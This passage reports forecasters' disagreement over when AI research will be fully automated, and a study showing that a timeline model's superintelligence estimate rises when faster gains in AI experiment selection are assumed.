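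Kokotajlo thinks AI companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. He expects weaknesses such as models' need for enormous amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly after that. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, although he expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. According to Patel, the two agree that their probabilities aren't hugely different and that society needs a plan in either case.

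Jaffe and Sherburn show how strongly such forecasts depend on whether AI keeps getting better at choosing experiments. They took a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, with values Kokotajlo chose in August, and replaced his assumption about this skill with the faster improvement they had measured. The model's estimated chance of superintelligence before 2030 rose from 46% to 69%, and its median date moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the recent trend continues, that it holds for experiments far larger than theirs, and that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at choosing experiments.
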